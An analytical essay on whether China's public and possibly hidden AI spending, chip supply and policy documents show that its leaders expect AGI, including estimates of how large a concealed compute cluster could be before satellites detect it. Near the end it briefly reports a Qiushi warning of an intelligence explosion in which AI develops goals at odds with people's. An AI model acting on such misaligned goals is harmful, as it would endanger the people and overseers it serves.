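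It is less clear that the American companies are paying for AGI. Brookings describes American spending on data centres as a giant bet on AGI, but Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence on investor calls, found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned it in October. Amazon justified its budget by predicting that its cloud business would grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. Epoch AI calculates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest presumably runs advertising systems, business software and smaller models, which would be worth paying for even without AGI.

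A larger state share of AI spending in China is poor evidence that Beijing believes in AGI more than Washington does. The US government spends 2.8 billion dollars on civilian AI research, about 0.01 per cent of GDP, and the four companies spend that much in a day and a half. Analysts who judged Washington only by its own spending, as they often judge Beijing, would conclude that it hardly cares about AI. But even a president who was certain that AGI would arrive in 2028 might see no reason to add public money to 730 billion dollars of private investment. Chinese leaders have more reason to add it, because their companies are poorer.

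Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to spend less, whatever they think of AGI. Epoch reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Investors have also given them less. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University's latest AI Index found that private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China.

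The shortage of chips makes Chinese spending even harder to interpret. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States.

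Huawei's sales show how limited China's supply of AI chips is. The company expects to sell about 12 billion dollars' worth this year, according to Tom's Hardware. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent spent 65 per cent of their budgets on servers and networking, as Google does, that would come to 65 billion dollars, more than five times Huawei's expected chip sales. They can spend some of it on other Chinese chips, on memory and on data centres abroad, but they may struggle to spend all of it well.

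Suppose one Chinese leader expects AGI soon and wants to spend 2 trillion yuan a year on data centres, while another only wants better factories and would spend 800 billion. If there are only enough chips for 800 billion yuan of data centres a year, both leaders would build about the same number. Statisticians call data like this censored, because everything above a limit looks the same. The total can show that a leader wanted to spend at least 800 billion, but not how much more.

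Prices and waiting lists are more informative than spending totals. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has postponed selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. The price of smuggled servers has also soared. If low expectations were holding back Chinese spending, chips would sit unsold and get cheaper. The shortage shows that Chinese companies want more compute than they can get, but not what the Politburo wants. The government also caused part of the shortage by refusing most of the H200s that Washington had agreed to sell.

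China's shortage of AI chips may ease or worsen in the next few years. Huawei's main problem today is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, of which Nvidia has 73 times as much. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories start making more. The Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless predicts that the chip shortage will worsen because demand is growing so fast. If chips became plentiful and state spending still didn't rise, it would be much harder to blame American export controls for the spending gap.

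## Whether a secret programme could be missing from the accounts

The comparisons so far are based only on money and machines that outsiders can see. If China's leaders took AGI as seriously as an earlier generation took the atomic bomb, they might hide the most important spending, as the US government hid the Manhattan Project's accounts from most of Congress.

Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a secret programme could be housed in Beijing Military City, a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres in the south-west of the capital, with signs of underground construction. Webster is a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but gives this as a personal opinion. The site's military purpose would explain the guards, and a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. Webster found no public evidence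 of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with a secret AGI programme would try to hide it.

If outsiders would see nothing whether or not a secret programme existed, then seeing nothing isn't evidence for or against it. To learn more, an analyst has to work out how large a programme could grow before somebody noticed.

### Where the money could be

The largest budget that could hide a secret programme is the military's, which outside estimates put at several hundred billion dollars a year. If it is $300 billion, 1 per cent would pay for a data centre like Huawei's at Horinger in a little over two years.

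Unpublished research calls could hide a topic more easily than a large sum. The AI megaproject may well have issued some, since its office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) labels the 2026 guideline "public" and includes defence among the programme's aims. But even a secret round ten times the size of the 2022 one would come to about 4.7 billion yuan, roughly a tenth of Horinger's estimated cost. Such a round could pay for a lot of research, but not for a frontier lab's computing.

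State companies and private labs could hide a programme's purpose while reporting its cost. A telecom company might lease a hall to a military customer and record only the rent, or a private lab might do secret work on chips it openly owns. Outsiders often can't tell who uses a site even when they can see it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 123,000 H100s, 1.5 times that of Horinger. Epoch used satellite images to work out when the buildings opened, but can only guess that ByteDance owns and uses the chips. If the state were secretly directing work there, the spending would already be in the totals, and analysts would be wrong only about what it was for.

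### What the military buys in public

Two CSET studies of published military contracts give a partial view of the armed forces' AI spending. One of them, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a published price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. If the others were of similar size, the total for all 2,857 would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year.

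The money went to 1,560 organisations. Those that won the most contracts were state defence companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties, but companies that report no state ownership won 764 in all. The value of the contracts grew steadily, from $162.8 million in the last eight months of 2023 to $183.2 million in the same months of 2024, with no sign of a sudden mobilisation.

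*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 of the military's requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence and surveillance. The military wanted software to help officers choose targets, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and tools to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. A buyer with such deadlines wants to adapt existing AI to particular military jobs. Training a frontier model would take far more money and probably more time.

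The military was also surprisingly open about sensitive work, probably because it wanted bids from commercial firms that had never supplied it. But a government would hardly advertise an AGI programme to thousands of small suppliers, so the documents are little help in judging whether one exists. Both studies leave out classified documents, and McFaul and colleagues note that companies that do well in public tenders can later win invitation-only contracts. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, so later researchers may see even less.

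### The secret chip-making machine

China has recently run at least one large secret technology programme. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. EUV machines print the smallest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

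Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Recruits received identity cards in false names, and one recruit found former colleagues at the site who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, and thousands of engineers took part. Huawei staff on chip projects often slept at work during the week, and managers kept the teams apart so that few people knew the whole plan. The wider chip strategy falls under the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, and one source said Huawei's chief executive briefs senior leaders on progress.

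When Reuters reported on the prototype, it was producing the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The name "Manhattan Project" came from Reuters' sources. The project's total cost isn't public.

The case shows that Beijing can organise thousands of people in secret and put a strategic goal ahead of quick profit, which is good evidence that it could run a large secret AI programme. But Chinese leaders devoted this effort to a machine that would free the country's whole chip industry from foreign suppliers, which they would want whether or not they expected AGI. If the race to AGI ended in 2028, a machine that may produce its first chips in 2030 would come too late.

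Still, one secret project is little evidence of which others exist. Analysts know about the Shenzhen machine because people talked to Reuters, and they wouldn't know about a better-kept secret.

The project also left public traces before the story came out. Huawei recruiters had approached ASML employees since at least 2020. An institute in Changchun that worked on the machine's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and a team in Shanghai under a former ASML manager filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Someone who had put these together could have guessed that China was working on EUV, though probably not how far it had got. A secret AGI programme would need to recruit well-known AI researchers, whose colleagues would notice if they vanished. It would also need tens of thousands of scarce chips running day and night, which the Shenzhen team could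 do without.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

Chips limit a secret programme more tightly than money does. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how many H100-equivalents China had from each source:

| Source | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
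| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

A secret programme would avoid the rented chips, because foreign companies run them. That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will add about 880,000 in 2026, based on how much memory the company can get. A secret programme could take part of that output without outsiders noticing, because the estimates are uncertain by hundreds of thousands.

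Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace, so they make a good test case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that dealers handled about 82 per cent (range 57 to 96) of the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Final buyers arranged the rest themselves, and those chips are much harder for journalists to discover.

If the state secretly obtained every chip that didn't pass through a dealer, put them all in one place and kept them working, it would have 18 per cent of 660,000, or about 119,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so this cluster would need about 155 megawatts.

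| Assumption | Largest hidden cluster | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of both ranges: 4% of 290,000 | 12,000 H100-equivalents | 15 MW |
| Middle estimates: 18% of 660,000 | 119,000 | 155 MW |
| Middle estimates, and front companies also buy a quarter of the dealers' chips | 254,000 | 330 MW |
| High end of both ranges: 43% of 1.6 million | 688,000 | 890 MW |

The middle estimate is nearly as large as the Ulanqab campus. Such a cluster, running at 35 per cent of its theoretical speed, could do the 10^26 calculations used in the earlier training examples in about four weeks. It would have about a ninth of the computing power of Colossus 2 but could still support a serious frontier programme.

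Assuming the state would get all the chips outside the dealers' market is generous, since private companies wanted them too. Buying through front companies is plausible, because the Shenzhen project used intermediaries to hide who was buying its parts. The scenario in the last row is very unlikely, since it requires both estimates to be wrong in the same direction. Newer Nvidia chips would need roughly half as much power for the same computing, while Huawei's would need about 60 per cent more than the table shows, judging by Horinger.

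A cluster that draws 155 megawatts is difficult to hide from satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or supermarket's. The threshold comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below.

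These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares several hiding places for a cluster of about 100,000. Underwater, divers would struggle to do the constant repairs that training needs. Mines and other underground sites are more practical, and an ordinary-looking industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention.

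Such a site would still have to get rid of its heat. If Webster's lake absorbed 155 megawatts and was one square kilometre in area and about three metres deep, it would warm by about one degree Celsius every day, before any losses to the air. Infrared satellites could detect the change unless the lake was much larger or the builders spread the heat over several outlets.

A secret cluster's power supply is easier to conceal than its heat. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power a cluster without using the public grid.

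The state could also divide the chips among many buildings. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that progress in training models across small clusters makes inspections less effective. To stay well below the satellite threshold, the state would need about 120 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, and a large training run spread across them would be very slow.

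A secret programme would probably be best hidden in a data centre that looked like any other. China has more than 1,000 data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that its database, which consists mostly of American sites, covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI could tell from spinning cooling fans and parked cars that a building at Horinger had opened, but those signs would not show whether the people inside were working on a secret project. To find that out, a foreign government would probably need an informant or intercepted messages.

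### How much the absence of a visible programme counts

The evidence is much stronger against a very large secret programme than against a small one. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a secret programme of a certain size exists. The second column gives a rough guess at the chance that outsiders would miss the programme if it existed.

| Size of the programme | Chance that outsiders would have missed it | Her estimate after finding nothing |
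|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 H100-equivalents | 95% | 19% |
| About 120,000 | 60% | 13% |
| More than 500,000 | 10% | 2% |

The middle row is the most debatable. Intelligence agencies may have seen much more than they have published, which would make their public silence weaker evidence against a secret programme. But a government with a secret programme of that size would have had a good reason to let in more H200s, because it could have allowed Alibaba or ByteDance to import them and then quietly taken a share. Beijing kept most of them out, which is some evidence against such a programme, though it might not have trusted American chips with its most secret work.

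A hidden cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents would use about 7 per cent of the AI compute inside China. In 1958, by contrast, the government ordered other projects to come second to nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders gave AGI that kind of priority today, they would have to take so many chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and the state telecom companies that thousands of employees and customers would notice. The lack of any such sign is good evidence that no crash programme of that size exists. But a secret AGI project with a few hundred researchers and 10,000 chips could exist without producing such signs, and even leaders who thought AGI unlikely might fund one as a cheap precaution.

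## How analysts read the same spending

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from China's public spending on AI. In September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that Beijing wants AI mainly for economic development. They saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. Less than three weeks later, Johnson (2025) argued in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that AGI had become an explicit goal of Party planning, combined with the spread of AI through industry.

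In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a debate that presented both cases, and judged the sceptic's stronger. Chan agreed with the sceptic in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) and in the Brookings article on China's several AI races. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in American Affairs in summer 2026, takes neither side and says that Beijing hasn't yet settled on one approach.

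| | Evidence from money | Evidence from speeches and policy texts | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Wire China** | No visible AGI project; plans to supply compute and data to firms of all sizes | Economic goals in a 2024 Party resolution; advisers' doubts about current AI | Leaders may not even want AGI |
| **Brookings** | Much larger American budgets; China's limits on H200 imports | Policies that promote AI in factories and robots | China is competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics |
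| **ChinaTalk's sceptic** | Small, scattered clusters; bank money spread over many industries | A *People's Daily* article with a modest definition of "AGI" | Top leaders don't expect AGI soon |
| **ChinaTalk's believer** | Big Fund III; Bank of China's programme; Alibaba's investment plan | The Politburo's 2023 statement | Export controls are what keep the clusters small |
| **Johnson** | Provincial prizes and subsidies; a Beijing city plan to pool compute | Xi's speeches in 2018 and 2025; national plans | Leaders think AGI is attainable |
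| **American Affairs** | National and city funds; computing vouchers | A five-year plan with more than 50 mentions of AI | Leaders are trying several approaches at once |

The best-known American call for a race came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Congress could sensibly do that even if Beijing weren't racing, so the recommendation is not in itself evidence of what China's leaders expect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing back to the State Council's 2017 plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American AI companies use the idea of a Chinese race to resist regulation. But companies can repeat a claim for selfish reasons and still be right, so the dispute can only be settled with evidence from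 China.

### Whether the official documents are about AGI

Johnson and Chan disagree about the State Council's August 2025 plan for AI+, its campaign to put AI into every part of the economy. Chan points out that the plan doesn't directly mention AGI. Johnson thinks it makes AGI a national benchmark anyway, because it would build the economy on foundation models and agents. But if all foundation models and agents count as AGI, then almost all Chinese AI spending is AGI spending, and Johnson's conclusion becomes hard to distinguish from the view that China is upgrading its industry.

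Johnson interprets Xi's speeches just as freely. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the uncharted parts of AI, and Johnson says this presupposed an ambition to build AGI, though Xi didn't use the term. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson calls that a tacit endorsement of AGI, but Xi could have said much the same about another technology, such as quantum computing, and Chan notes that he didn't mention AGI then either.

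The evidence for Johnson's view became stronger in March 2026, when the five-year plan for 2026–30 called for exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the 2017 plan had used the term once in a passage on research. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that "general-purpose AI" is no longer a workable translation, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately.

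The Wire China essay's statement that leaders had yet to make AGI a national target needs some qualification, because the plan has a clause on AGI. But the clause gives no budget or date, and Qian adds that the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), a brief on the Party's recommendations for the plan, says they treat AI as a general-purpose technology for raising productivity. DigiChina's *Forum* interprets the plan's approach to computing as an attempt to stop local officials wasting money on data centres and to move more organisations onto shared cloud services.

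### Whether the money points to a race

Chan proposes three signs of a race: Beijing importing as many H200s as it can, taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba to pool their computing power, and making labs keep their best models secret. In February 2026, Chan saw none of these signs.

The import limits are the best evidence of the three, because they deprived Chinese labs of computing power they badly wanted. The lack of a takeover is weaker evidence, since a government could direct the work of a few large private sites without owning them. The openness of Chinese models is weaker still, because a country that is behind can gain from publishing its models and might want secrecy only after taking the lead. Publishing attracts developers and makes it harder for foreign rivals to charge high prices.

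The Brookings article relies more on what companies do than on what the state buys. Moonshot, for example, has trained a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which saves memory. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But any lab short of chips will try to use them efficiently, even one that expects AGI in two years. Brookings itself attributes China's approach partly to American export controls and smaller budgets.

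Johnson's argument is harder to test against a budget. Johnson treats frontier research and wide use as two halves of one strategy, so the argument would fit a state that put 95 per cent of its money into factories as well as one that put 95 per cent into frontier labs. The idea is reasonable. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain*, also thinks that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely, and CSET's researchers see Wuhan's deployment of AI as a way to develop AGI. Heavy spending on adoption therefore doesn't count much against the view that China's leaders expect AGI, but it doesn't support that view either.

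Johnson's spending evidence is mostly local. In 2023, Anhui province helped run a national competition for general AI with more than 300 teams. Some winning projects could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. A province that wanted new companies would make the same offer to battery makers, so the subsidies are weak evidence that China's leaders expect AGI.

ChinaTalk's believer has a stronger example in Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme. At its launch, the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, described large AI models as a pillar of national security and named computing centres in the eight national hubs as a priority. The sceptic replies that Baidu had a version of its chatbot ready in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public. A government that thought every month mattered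 would probably have let Baidu go ahead.

Some of the state's support for DeepSeek would never appear in a budget. Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that provincial officials were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports. Officials evidently thought the lab was important almost a year before the national AI fund bought shares in it. Singer and Sheehan explain this without appealing to AGI. In their account, Beijing tightens its control of technology when it feels strong and uses technology to promote growth when it feels weak. In 2025 it was confident about AI and worried about the economy, so it had reasons to do both.

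### How Chinese officials and scholars explain the spending

Chinese officials usually say they support AI for the sake of growth. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua said that Xi's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 treated AI as a new engine of the world economy that should serve every industry. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, writes that governments and companies everywhere are pouring resources into AI because they see it as decisive for their future position. Zhou describes AI first of all as a tool people have made to raise productivity.

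More specific explanations are similar. According to Chan, Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, described the computing network as a long-term project to make better use of scattered capacity. Liu was writing in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. The city of Beijing planned to add 50 EFLOPS in the second half of 2026. In *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI*, Deng (2026) connects this plan with the city's hopes for a "token economy". Qian quotes Gong Ke, who leads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, as saying that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand idea of AGI.

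Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI, was less modest. According to ChinaTalk, he wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong", and "strong AI" is often another name for AGI.

Statements like these are easy to make, and some were meant for foreigners. Xi was addressing an international conference, where a promise to reach AGI first would have been tactless. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China won't join "unrestrained international competition", which ChinaTalk's believer likewise dismisses as diplomacy. Liu's article is harder to dismiss, because *Qiushi* is written for the Party's own officials and Liu's account matches how the state has built the network so far.

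Many Chinese writers also deny that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip sales to China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes how the state-run China Daily attacked the American view of AI as a contest with a single winner. Chinese experts made the same complaint in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a practical reason at a conference that Chan describes. He said Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once somebody has shown that it works, and sometimes improve on it, as they did with electric cars.

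Leaders who agreed with Yao might expect AGI and still see little reason to hurry, because they would think coming second would do China little harm. The evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI is therefore stronger than the evidence that its leaders don't believe in it, and The Wire China and Chan sometimes infer the second from the first too readily. But Yao works for a company, and the Politburo may be more worried about coming second.

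### Whether Americans use the wrong measures

American Affairs criticises Americans for judging China by their own favourite measures, which are the test scores of the best models, the size of data centres and the date AGI will arrive. Chinese leaders may sincerely think that most of the benefits will go to whoever uses AI most widely. Some local payments fit this view. Hangzhou gives a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for an AI product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

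The complaint is fair if the question is which country will gain more from AI. It matters less for finding out whether Chinese leaders expect AGI, because that requires evidence about AGI regardless of who first raised the question.

But Americans may be looking for the wrong kind of AGI programme. Qian explains that leading American labs hope to reach AGI through AI that writes code and does AI research, and so helps to build its own successor. Many Chinese scientists think a machine also has to learn by acting in the physical world. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025, at the session where Xi talked about seizing the advantage.

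If the leaders were persuaded, some of the money for robots is also money for AGI. That could include the national AI fund's stakes in two robot makers and local governments' funding for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. Qian thinks the state is more likely to be supporting robots because China's workforce is shrinking. Counting the robot money raises the upper limit on what China could be spending on AGI, but it doesn't show that any leader intends the money for that purpose.

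A project's label also doesn't show what the project is for. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported that its system, which feeds records of its own work back into training, had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. An American lab might well call this a step towards self-improving AI, but the institute presented it as support for AI+. An analyst who searched only for the word "AGI" would miss that project and find plenty of irrelevant results, such as the AGI Bar in Shanghai, which Qian mentions in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*.

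### How the arguments have held up in 2026

Chan's three signs can be checked against what Beijing did later in the year:

| Sign of a race | February 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Importing as many H200s as possible | Beijing was cautious | Beijing allowed limited purchases in July but kept most H200s out |
| Pooling companies' computing power | No sign of it | A draft plan would link scattered sites by 2028; no sign that the state would take over private data centres |
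| Making labs keep their models secret | Labs published their best models | Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu published new ones; Beijing was reportedly considering export limits |

Export limits would be the clearest change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes press reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most advanced models. At the Shanghai conference, lab leaders said the government had not pressed them to stop publishing, and Xi again praised open source.

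The 4 trillion yuan forecast for the computing network is harder to explain for analysts who don't think China is racing to build AGI, because it is far larger than any sum they were discussing in 2025. They can reply that companies should provide most of the money, but this argument would be weaker if the central government borrowed to build data centres, as the June draft proposed.

Johnson predicted more prescriptive targets for computing, model capability and the use of agents, and some of these have appeared. MIIT wants 9,800 EFLOPS of computing power by 2030, and the AI megaproject now sets target success rates for scientific agents. But a government that wanted industrial upgrading could easily set such targets too. The state's stakes in the labs fit less well with Johnson's description of a "single, state-directed project", because Liang Wenfeng kept control of DeepSeek and the national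 AI fund also invested in its competitor, Moonshot. The limits on foreign chips fit Johnson's emphasis on independence from foreign technology, provided that China's leaders think they have time to wait for better domestic chips.

One of the arguments made by ChinaTalk's sceptic no longer holds. The sceptic pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had far higher valuations than the major Chinese AI start-ups, none of which was valued above 3.3 billion dollars in early 2025. That comparison left out DeepSeek, which had no outside investors at the time. By October 2026 investors valued DeepSeek at about 90 billion dollars. ChinaTalk had also said that a radical concentration of resources, together with a change in official language, could be a sign of a race. The language has begun to change, but the state has not concentrated its resources in that way.

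The Wire China essay and Johnson's both predate this evidence. Chan reached much the same conclusion in the Brookings article as in the newsletter a few weeks earlier. But Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, consulted a dozen experts and found that confidence that China lacks interest in AGI was weakening. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe.

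Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. In early 2025, ChinaTalk had called it one priority among many. Sheehan still thinks Xi values AI mainly for what it can do for other industries. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly reports that officials concentrate on state control and wide domestic use. Much of the evidence that has made people less certain, such as the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, is about companies, so it gives little information about the government's own budget.

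*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November the journal *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it didn't call for a slowdown, but Sheehan and Zhuang found that some influential members of China's AI policy community were interested in slowing development. If China's leaders came to share the fear expressed in the article, they might spend less on frontier AI because they had started to take AGI seriously.
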